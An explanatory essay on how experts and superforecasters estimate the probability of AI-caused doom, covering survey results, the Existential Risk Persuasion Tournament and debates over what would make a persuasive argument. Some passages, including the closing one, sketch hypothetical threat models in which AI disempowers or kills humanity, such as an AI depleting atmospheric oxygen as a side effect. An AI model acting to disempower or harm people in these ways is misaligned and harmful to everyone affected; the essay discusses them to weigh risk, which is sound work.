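# Can forecasters who think AI doom unlikely be persuaded by argument, and what would a decisive argument be?

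## What is p(doom), and whose estimates are low?

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an extreme disaster for humanity. Online rationalists have used the term since at least 2009, and it reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about AI. Estimates cover almost the whole scale, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom) as a best guess and adds that there is no scientific method for calculating the odds.

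Forecasters with the best records in prediction tournaments mostly give low estimates of p(doom), and people who work on AI risk mostly give much higher ones. If the low estimates are right, much talent and political attention is going to the wrong danger, and if the high ones are right, some of the world's most careful forecasters are reassuring people who ought to be alarmed. It therefore matters whether argument can change the low estimates, and what a decisive argument would be. A decisive argument here means one that should take a competent, initially doubtful reader most of the way to its conclusion.

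### Which disaster, by when, and on what condition

A p(doom) given on its own leaves out most of what a reader needs to compare it with another, starting with the outcome it refers to. "Doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, or an AI catastrophe, which several surveys define as an AI-caused event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The umbrella term, "existential catastrophe", covers extinction and comparably lasting collapses, but even specialists find its boundaries unclear. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion itself unclear and examines several rival definitions, some based on lost expected value and others on lost potential.

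One person's p(doom) can more than double depending on which outcomes count as doom. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that building it would cause human extinction.

An estimate's deadline matters at least as much. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate is unusual in specifying both the outcome and the deadline. People who doubt that AI is a serious danger this century may still think catastrophe fairly likely over a longer period. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from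 the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that AI skeptics in one research project gave a 30% chance to catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

People also seldom state the conditions behind their estimates. One person may be answering "if development continues unimpeded" and another "all things considered, including whatever governments do". Suppose someone thinks that unimpeded development carries a 20% risk and is also 90% sure that governments will step in and remove it. Their all-things-considered estimate is then 2%, even though their view of the technology is alarming. A commenter on the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that the term makes the risk sound like a constant of nature when it depends on how people respond. A reader of Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, objects to the common inference that low forecasts show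 regulation to be unnecessary, since the forecasters may be assuming that regulation will come.

The question "what is your p(doom)?" also doesn't specify whether to account for other people's opinions, so a person can honestly give two different answers. In 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account.

Isaac King (2024) argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that a high number has become a way to signal group membership, and he recommends replacing the term with a more specific description. Tim Harford, in a *Financial Times* column of September 2026, wonders whether the ritual exchange of estimates is a way of avoiding the serious conversation. Both have a point about numbers given alone, but a probability that specifies the outcome, date and conditions is still the most compact way to record what somebody believes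 and whether it has changed.

### How superforecasters earn the title

A superforecaster is a generalist with a top record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The word comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran between 2011 and 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on questions about world affairs, such as whether a given leader would still hold office on a given date. Each year the project named roughly the most accurate 2% superforecasters. Most stayed near the top the following year, which they would not have done if luck explained their scores.

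The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry, as Harford summarizes it, was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This works only for questions that resolve, and waiting is of little use when the forecast is about human extinction or the deadline is 2100. Most tournament questions resolve within a year or two, so that is the range in which superforecasters have shown their skill. Nobody has had time to check whether it extends to forecasts over decades.

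The record is also thin on small probabilities, though this gets less notice. If one forecaster gives an event a 0.38% chance, another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are about 0.00001 and 0.0009, a difference too small to notice among the scores on ordinary questions. Even over a hundred similar questions, the first forecaster expects no events or perhaps one, and the second expects three. A good record on questions with probabilities of 20% or 70% therefore gives little evidence that a forecaster can tell a one-in-thirty chance from a one-in-three-hundred chance, and much of the dispute over AI is about differences like that.

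Superforecasters' views still have some value. They have shown that they can weigh mixed evidence without overreacting, and they habitually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. They are usually compared with domain experts (participants chosen for their knowledge of the subject), most of whom have not shown any forecasting skill over any time horizon.

### What AI researchers answered, and what a median leaves out

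The largest body of expert answers for the period comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied in October 2023. Everyone received a question about the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nearly everyone also received one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

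| Outcome in question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact (e.g. human extinction), assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

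The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. Surveys of this kind report it because a few extreme answers can change the mean a lot. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 30% and 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is about 23%. If the last two answers were 3% and 4% instead, the mean would fall to about 2% and the median would stay the same.

The drawback of that stability is that the median stays the same whether the upper half is mildly worried or terrified. In the first row of the table, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. The half of respondents who answered 5% or less contribute at most 2.5 points to that mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right picture should act on the mean, while someone who suspects that the high answers are careless or exaggerated for effect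 has reason to prefer the median.

The median in the table's second row is twice the median in the first, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment and so cannot be the more probable outcome. Different people answered the two questions, but chance is a poor explanation because the 2022 edition had the same reversal. Wording alone can probably change estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

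The way a question is asked may shift estimates far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost six orders of magnitude apart, depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X". In an October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey, Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This seems a fair answer for AI researchers, but the lay public's percentages still look unreliable.

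Others object to who took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions take the "AI-doomer" perspective. If many unworried researchers also declined, the results would overstate how worried researchers are. Grace points out that the invitation did not mention risk and that only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Stronger evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline figure. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, which is a more serious limitation. Some written comments suggest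 that disempowerment and other disasters make up much of the figure.

Researchers gave these answers in 2023, and the journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), describes the respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes had also been 5% in 2016 and 2022. Grace ran a fourth edition in 2024 and in October 2025 described its results as "coming soon". Hanania cites a survey from December 2024, possibly the same one, in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment, a quarter gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Aaron Scher of MIRI also mentioned a median of about 10% in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for the chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The 2023 extinction questions did not include the condition "if we keep building it",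 and they counted disempowerment as well as death. One of them already had a median of 10%, so the newer figure would not by itself show that opinion has changed.

Smaller polls show the same spread. Cybernews, a news outlet, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control is before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one Gothenburg university answered 60–80%, others called the risk low, and some thought too little is known to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

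### Measuring a change of mind

Percentage points are a bad unit for tracking persuasion. Going from 50% to 51% is hardly a change of mind, whereas going from 0.5% to 1.5% triples the estimate. Odds handle this better. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence acts on them by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

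Suppose one old dam in a hundred has a hidden crack, so the prior odds of a crack are 1 to 99. An instrument sounds an alarm at 80% of cracked dams and 10% of intact ones, which gives an alarm a likelihood ratio of 8. After an alarm, the odds are 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5%. Each doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence, so the alarm supplies three bits (8 = 2 × 2 × 2). A second alarm from an independent instrument of the same quality would raise the odds to 64 to 99, or about 39%. If passing trucks can set off both instruments, the second alarm adds very little evidence. Similarly, when ten essays all rely on one premise, the other nine add very little to the first.

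A colleague might start from 10%, perhaps because this dam stands on bad ground. After the first alarm, the colleague is at 47% and the engineer is at 7.5%. They agree on how reliable the alarm is, and both have updated by three bits, but the colleague would evacuate the valley while the engineer might order another test. People can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree widely if they started far apart and the evidence is modest.

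On this scale, the disagreement about AI doom does not look enormous. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, a gap of three bits. About eight bits separate 0.38% from even odds. Informed people differ by a factor of ten to a hundred, and a few good pieces of independent evidence ought to close much of that gap. Yet 80,000 Hours reports that the tournament's two camps debated at length and barely converged.

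## What makes an argument for AI doom neither bad nor weak?

Few doubters say in advance what sort of argument would change their minds, but Logan Zoellner does in *Most arguments for AI doom are either bad or weak*. Zoellner posted it in October 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many regulars are more worried about AI than Zoellner is. Zoellner put p(doom), the probability of a universe populated by AI that has no moral worth, at 2–20%. Nearly all of that came from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) arrives soon. Zoellner put the chance of doom below 1% if AGI arrives after 2040.

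Zoellner calls an argument bad if it is a long list of claims, most without evidence and some obviously wrong. The main example is Yudkowsky's essay *A List of Lethalities*, which Zoellner faults for lacking a single line of reasoning and relying on doubtful assumptions, such as an analogy with human evolution. Zoellner calls an argument weak if it consists only of the claims that AGI will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AGI could therefore doom everyone. Zoellner ignores the bad arguments and counts the weak ones together as one bit of evidence, because most seem to be rewordings of each other.

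On this account, a strong argument fits into a sentence or two, and every claim in it is either self-evident or supported by evidence. For example, it is self-evident that AGI would be made of atoms, but the claim that it would share no human values needs evidence.

Zoellner's example of a strong argument is about nuclear power. Experts agree that nuclear power costs more than solar. Zoellner thinks they are wrong, because regulators require nuclear plants to be "as safe as possible", which inflates the cost and prevents nuclear from ever being cheaper than energy sources without such a rule. Someone who disagrees can ask how much of the cost comes from regulation, or whether any country builds reactors for less.

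The example is a little awkward because it explains why nuclear power is expensive, which doesn't refute the experts' claim. It also doesn't show that nuclear would beat solar under looser rules. But it gives a doubter something to check, which seems more useful than being short. Even so, a good form doesn't guarantee that an argument will have much effect. AnthonyC, a commenter, remarks that a great many people understand these points about nuclear power and have still failed to sway politics.

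### How far one bit goes

Zoellner starts from 13%, the price at the time on Manifold, a play-money betting site, for a question about whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. Zoellner says that adding one bit for the weak arguments raises this to 30%.

One bit of evidence raises a probability of 13% to 23%, not to Zoellner's 30%. A probability of 13% means odds of 13 to 87. One bit doubles the odds to 26 to 87, and 26 out of 113 is 23%. Zoellner probably divided 26 by 87, which gives 0.30, and treated the result as a probability. Reaching 30% would take a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, or 1.5 bits. The correction helps Zoellner's case, because the figure was offered as an upper limit, on the assumption that nobody betting on Manifold had ever heard that AGI might be dangerous.

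Most superforecasters start much lower than 13%. In a 2023 project that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, the skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Moving from the skeptics' odds (about 1 to 832) to the concerned group's (1 to 4) requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208, or 7.7 bits. The table applies both amounts of evidence to three starting points. These forecasts differ somewhat in outcome and deadline, so only the arithmetic is comparable.

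| Starting estimate | After 1 bit | After 7.7 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (median skeptic, 2023 project) | 0.24% | 20% |
| 5% (median AI researcher, 2023 survey) | 9.5% | 92% |
| 13% (Manifold price, 2024) | 23% | 97% |

An argument strong enough to bring a skeptic to 20% would make Zoellner almost certain of doom. A "strong argument" in Zoellner's sense could therefore be much too weak to persuade a superforecaster.

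In everyday life, 7.7 bits is not much evidence. Xu estimates in *Strong evidence is common* that hearing a stranger give their name as "Mark Xu" provides about 24 bits, because it raises the odds that this is their name from one in a million to about 20 to 1. The evidence is that strong because people rarely lie about their names, but they often produce persuasive arguments for false conclusions. Suppose there is an argument as good as the one under consideration for every true claim about the far future and for 5% of false ones. Hearing such an argument then gives a likelihood ratio of 20, which takes a skeptic from 0.12% to 2.3%. A ratio of 208 would require that fewer than one false claim in 200 have an argument that good. A reader who can check the premises doesn't have to rely on how often false claims have good arguments, and this is the best case for Zoellner's insistence on evidence.

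### Is brevity a fair demand?

Zoellner wants arguments to be short because every added "therefore" is another chance to be wrong. RobertM, another commenter, calls this obviously mistaken. The number of sentences an argument needs depends on how much the two people arguing already agree on. Many of the sentences in a long argument are there to explain or to prevent misreadings, and they don't all have to be true for the conclusion to stand.

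Leaving premises unstated makes an argument shorter but no more probable. A cardiologist can tell a colleague "her troponin is up, it's probably a heart attack", but would need several minutes to justify the same diagnosis to the patient's family, and the diagnosis is equally probable in both conversations. TAG, who otherwise sides with Zoellner against RobertM, makes the general point that a conclusion's probability depends on how many steps it requires and how likely each one is, whether or not anybody states them.

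RobertM also tried to meet the standard, arguing that AI won't have values friendly to humans because nobody knows how to give an AI any particular set of values and most people at the frontier don't see this as a problem they need to solve. RobertM called the argument self-evidently true, noted that Zoellner and many others disagree, and asked what should happen next. Zoellner answered that a fact can't be self-evident if many people dispute it. That is reasonable, but "self-evident" then means little more than "already accepted by the audience". TAG found hidden steps too, including the assumptions that AIs will act on values at all and that a coherent set of human values exists.

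AnthonyC argues from hardware. The human brain is slow and runs on about 20 watts, so a machine with human-level reasoning would be superhuman from the start. It could do an hour's thinking every second, along a thousand lines at once, and AnthonyC would expect to lose to it at anything that depends on thinking or reaction time. These premises are fairly easy to accept, but they concern who would win a conflict, and a doubter may want to know why a conflict would happen.

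More detailed arguments drew a different objection. A commenter called tailcalled argued that states and companies now look after people because they are made of people, and that AI will weaken this dependence. Zoellner split the argument into about ten claims and added a third category of failure, for arguments that assume one specific, unlikely path to AGI and then show that this path is bad. Even if each of ten claims were 75% likely, the chance that all ten hold would be only about 6%. Tailcalled replied that some of the claims were alternatives, so they didn't all have to hold.

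Very few arguments for AI doom fit the third category. Zoellner can call a general argument weak and a detailed one improbable, and several detailed ones together start to look like a list. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* carefully lays out the case for doom step by step before criticizing it, but even that presentation would probably fail because it is too long. A short argument could still succeed if somebody has tested its main premise.

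### When a long list counts as one argument

Zoellner ignores long lists because people notice the arguments that favor their own side. Anyone who receives a hundred arguments for doom can find a hundred against it. This is a good reason to give a list less weight, but hardly a reason to ignore it.

Jonah Sinick's *Many weak arguments vs one relatively strong argument* defends lists of weak arguments. Sinick had looked for a single strong argument for or against working on AI risk, and kept changing position as new evidence came in. Some other people's views held up better, and Sinick came to think this was because they pooled many weak, independent arguments. Sinick's example is the claim that majoring in a quantitative subject raises earnings. Sinick gives six weak arguments for it and assumes each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all six fail only about 1.5%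 of the time. Some of the objections to the arguments overlap, so Sinick settles for about 90% confidence in the claim.

The method fails when all the evidence has the same cause. Sinick imagines an investor who sees a growing sector, enthusiastic colleagues and impressive people moving in, all because of a bubble. Readers also objected that people can easily invent weak arguments for whichever side they prefer. In *Some clarifications concerning my many weak arguments post*, Sinick agrees that this is a weakness but thinks it is smaller than it looks, because the method doesn't allow choosing a position first and then collecting arguments for it.

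A useful test for a list of arguments for AI doom is how many would survive if a premise they share were false. Suppose each of five arguments is worth one bit alone, meaning it doubles the odds of doom. If the arguments are independent, together they multiply the odds by 32 and raise a skeptic's probability from 0.12% to 3.7%. If all five depend on the premise that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, a skeptic who rejects that premise can reject them all at once, and together they may be worth barely more than one bit.

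Zoellner allows a single bit for all the weak arguments, which assumes that they overlap almost completely, but some don't. The commenter avturchin lists catastrophes that don't require the AI to have a motive: a person uses a narrow AI to design a virus, a system that runs the whole planet makes a disastrous error, or an AI arms race leads to a world war. A skeptic who thinks AI will never want anything still has to consider these. But a virus or a war might well leave survivors, and neither would obviously fill the universe with worthless machines, so they add less to the probability of doom in Zoellner's sense than to the probability of an AI catastrophe.

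Avturchin goes further and argues that there are dozens of independent ways for AI to cause a mass extinction event, each with a chance of around 10%, so the chance that at least one happens is more than 99%. It would take 44 such ways to pass 99%, and the conclusion depends on the 10% estimate. TFD argues in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that slightly overestimating the chance of each of many routes to an outcome can lead to a huge overestimate of the chance of the outcome. Twenty independent routes at 3% each give a total risk of 46%, but if the true figure for each is 0.5%, the total is under 10%. Few people can tell 3% from 0.5% by intuition.

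Skeptics can misuse the same arithmetic. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, supposes there are ten arguments against doom, each with a 20% chance of being right, and that the doomers are wrong if even one of them is right. The chance that the doomers are wrong is then 89%. This calculation, too, assumes that the arguments are independent. If they are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 20%. Avturchin's and Hanania's methods are equally easy to use, and they give nearly opposite answers.

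Padding a list of arguments can also make it less persuasive. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) ran four experiments in which people read one strong argument for a proposal, either alone or with other arguments. In one, the proposal was a full-body health check for young adults, which readers rated on a five-point scale.

| What readers saw | Average attitude |
|---|---|
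| Strong argument alone | 3.56 |
| Strong argument and three clearly weak ones | 3.11 |
| Strong argument and three moderate ones | 4.07 |

Clearly weak arguments also lowered support for a railway line and a swimming-pool renovation. In the remaining experiment, on a cultural center, the supposedly weak arguments raised support, and Obermaier and Koch think readers found them too close in strength to the strong one. Each group had only about 35 to 60 people, and few readers would have had firm views on the topics. Still, an article from the Rotman School of Management describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Among people paying close attention, nine arguments persuaded better than three if they were strong and worse if they were weak.

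Readers who judge a set of arguments by its average quality may be judging the source. A commenter on *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* says that averaging is a poor way to evaluate arguments but a decent, quick way to evaluate whoever produces them. Somebody who offers a silly argument alongside an impressive one probably can't tell them apart, so the impressive one is more likely to have a hidden flaw. This reasoning is sensible when the reader can't check the impressive argument, but a reader who can check it has no need to consider the silly ones, and would lose the best argument by dismissing the whole list.

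### A market price as a starting point

Zoellner asks readers not to dispute the market's 13%. But *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* points out that people who bet on human extinction and turn out to be right will be dead, while those who bet against it can earn more elsewhere than by waiting decades. A trader who cared only about winning would sell the price down toward zero whatever they believed about AI, so a price of 13% must partly reflect people using the market to register an opinion. Rotatingpaguro, a commenter on Zoellner's post, adds that because the question closes in 2100, traders are really betting on what other traders will believe in a few years.

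Zoellner replied that people who bet play money probably answer in good faith, and that several markets and surveys agree on roughly 5–10%, which suggests that none of the methods is badly wrong. Another commenter, Amalthea, said the agreement shows only that the methods are highly correlated. Zoellner makes the same complaint about arguments for doom, and it applies at least as well to these forecasts, since many of the bettors have presumably seen the surveys.

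The wording of the question matters too. *If humanity survives to 2100*, a Manifold market on what experts will by then consider the right estimate of AI risk for 2023, stood at 38%. The market is thinly traded, so that number means little, but its wording avoids the problem that people who bet on extinction can't collect if they are right. One bit of evidence, which doubles the odds, would move someone from 38% to 55%.

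One commenter also objected to calling any of these figures a consensus, because they are medians or means of very wide distributions. Someone who defers to the experts could honestly start from either the AI researchers' median of 5% or their mean of 16%.

A survey median is still a sensible starting point for someone who hasn't looked into the subject. It is less useful as a standard for testing the arguments, because it isn't strictly a prior. Some respondents have already heard the arguments and taken them into account. Zoellner sees this, and tells Amalthea that only a valid argument based on evidence the bettors don't already have could justify a different number. Under that rule, a famous argument can't change Zoellner's estimate, however good it is. The rule also depends on the crowd having weighed the famous arguments properly. AI researchers who had barely thought about the subject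 gave the same median as the rest, so it is hard to know how much thought anyone gave those arguments.

### Who has to make the case?

Zoellner thinks that anyone who disagrees with expert opinion bears the burden of proof and should be able to explain in a few words why they disagree.

Seth Herd, a commenter who works on AI safety, agrees that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but says the same of the arguments for survival. Herd compares the debate to arguing, before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine, about whether people would survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. The answer depends on the engineering and the pilot, so progress requires working out specific scenarios. Until that is done, the answer depends mostly on the starting probability, which Herd puts near 50% because no species has ever designed something smarter than itself. On this view,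 both sides need to argue for their position. Zoellner replied that someone so far from the consensus should have a reason they can explain, and that having thought about it a lot doesn't count as one.

Starting at 50% has its own problem, because the figure depends on how one divides up the future. If the possibilities are doom and survival, doom gets one half, but if they are extinction, permanent loss of control and a good outcome, doom covers the first two and gets two thirds. Another commenter objected that people can't worry about every conceivable danger, so they need something that sets AI apart before they worry about it.

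Tailcalled gives a better reason for starting with a low probability, at least for speedboats. Builders don't want to sell deadly boats, customers are less likely to recommend them, and governments go after careless manufacturers. Most technologies become safer in this way, and Zoellner likewise argues that technology has on average made the world less violent. But this process requires people to survive accidents and learn from them. Tailcalled adds that the worst events are so much larger than typical ones that a single one could outweigh the historical average. The case for giving AI the same low starting probability as an ordinary technology therefore depends on whether its early failures will be small enough to correct, and people can look for evidence on that.

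Vladimir Nesov, also commenting on the post, doubts that either side can meet the burden of proof. Nesov says that priors aren't arguments and are hard to turn into them. If Zoellner had to justify a low prior to someone who started at 50%, the justification might sound as tangential and unconvincing as the case for doom sounds to Zoellner.

Part of the trouble is that "burden of proof" can mean the burden of persuading Zoellner or the burden of showing which estimate is right. Anyone who wants to change Zoellner's mind has to supply reasons, but Zoellner's number isn't right just because nobody has supplied them. The burden may also depend on what the number is used for. Several commenters pointed out that 2–20% is not low, and one said it would still make AI the most important issue in the world. Drug regulators require the manufacturer to show that a medicine is safe. Someone who accepted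 every one of Zoellner's estimates could still apply that rule to AI and ask its developers for a strong argument that it is safe.

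## What happened when forecasters were paid to persuade each other?

Two years before Zoellner's post, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock helps to run, held a much larger test of whether people who disagree about catastrophe can reach agreement by arguing. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, 169 participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war and other dangers would kill much or all of humanity. They wrote down their reasons and debated them, with cash prizes for useful arguments. FRI hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgment would produce a shared estimate. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

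### Recruits, teams and prizes

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes the recruitment in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI wrote to university labs, companies and think tanks that work on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, and asked its contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied, and analysts used the applicants' publications and work history to judge who counted as an expert. FRI approached many of the superforecasters personally.

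The final group had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialized in AI. A post on the AI results by Rose Hadshar and FRI reverses the totals, but its tables show that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a serious danger. This probably raised the experts' estimates. Other selection effects worked in the opposite direction. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to join. Three superforecasters declined to take part, telling him that they thought the experts were wrong and that they would rather do things like crossword puzzles.

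Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, and they wrote more than five million words.

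For questions about 2024 and 2030, FRI set money aside to reward accuracy once the answers were known. It used a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected result when they report exactly what they believe. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%.

A bonus payable in 2100 would be a poor incentive, so for long-run questions FRI paid participants for predicting each other's answers. Participants also gave their own estimates, which FRI's headline results use, but no money depended on these. Paying for predictions of other people's answers at least avoids the problem that nobody could collect on a correct prediction of extinction.

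The prizes for persuasion went to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Participants earned nothing for changing their own minds about AI in 2100, so the money gave them more reason to argue well than to listen. This made the tournament a weaker test of persuasion than its name suggests. FRI had a good reason not to pay people to change their minds, though, because doing so would have produced insincere changes.

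### How far the two groups moved

FRI used the 10% threshold for an AI catastrophe and counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction. The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
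| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't gloomier about everything. For asteroids, both could start from the rate of past impacts, and no comparable data exist for AI. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, though he can't rule out that some people are just too optimistic or too pessimistic. If someone's low estimate for AI does rest on a belief that civilization is resilient,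 an argument about AI alone may not change their mind.

Before participants talked to each other, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. Karger points out that the gap in percentage points roughly halved, while the ratio between the groups stayed at around ten.

The experts' odds of doom fell by about one bit, or roughly half. The superforecasters spent months hearing the case for doom, but their odds also fell, by 0.4 bits. The gap between the groups shrank from 3.7 bits to 3.0 because the experts moved further.

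Even the experts may have changed their forecasts for reasons other than persuasion. Karger mentions that news during the tournament, such as growing attention to AI safety, could have reassured them. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, which is doubtful because the participants had been discussing them for months.

According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Dropout can change the median forecast even if nobody changes their mind. If five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 3%. Karger calls the dropout a big problem for measuring changes of belief, but he trusts the final figures because the people who stayed changed their forecasts so little, and he thinks those who left would have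 done the same.

The groups agreed more about what to do. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among different dangers, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Karger wonders whether the tournament had people arguing about the wrong thing. If both groups would make the same decision, their eightfold disagreement about the probability matters little to it.

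### Predicting the other side's numbers

FRI calls the skill of predicting other participants' forecasts "intersubjective accuracy", and the method of rewarding it "reciprocal scoring". In theory, people who know they will be paid for matching a well-informed group's unseen answers do best by working out what a well-informed person would conclude.

Karger and colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would resolve soon. One third had no incentive, another third earned money for accuracy, and the rest earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one.

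In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk from every source. The table compares each group's median estimates for 2100 with the medians for the fifth of that group who predicted best.

| Group | AI catastrophe, everyone | AI catastrophe, best fifth | AI extinction, everyone | AI extinction, best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% | 0.38% | 0.088% |
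| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0.24% |

The scores are weak evidence that the people who understood both sides best sided with the skeptics. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people, and they may have scored well because of their views. Most people use their own opinion as a rough guide to other people's, so an expert who thinks the risk is 0.3% will tend to guess the superforecasters' median better than one who thinks it is 20%, even if 20% were the right answer.

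Superforecasters predicted other people's forecasts better than experts did, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

This last result shows that the superforecasters knew roughly how worried the experts were, so ignorance of the experts' opinion doesn't explain the failure to converge. It doesn't show whether they understood the experts' reasons. Someone can learn from a survey that AI researchers say "about 5%" without being able to reproduce a single argument for it. To test understanding, FRI could have asked superforecasters to write the case for doom well enough that the experts would accept it as their own.

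### The reasons each side gave

Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. Many people with low estimates thought killing nearly everyone would be too hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no reason to exterminate villagers in Papua New Guinea because, like raccoons, they pose no threat to it.

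The worried side replied that an AI needn't hunt anybody down. As a side effect of another project, it might remove something people depend on, for instance by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. It might also invent weapons nobody has thought of yet.

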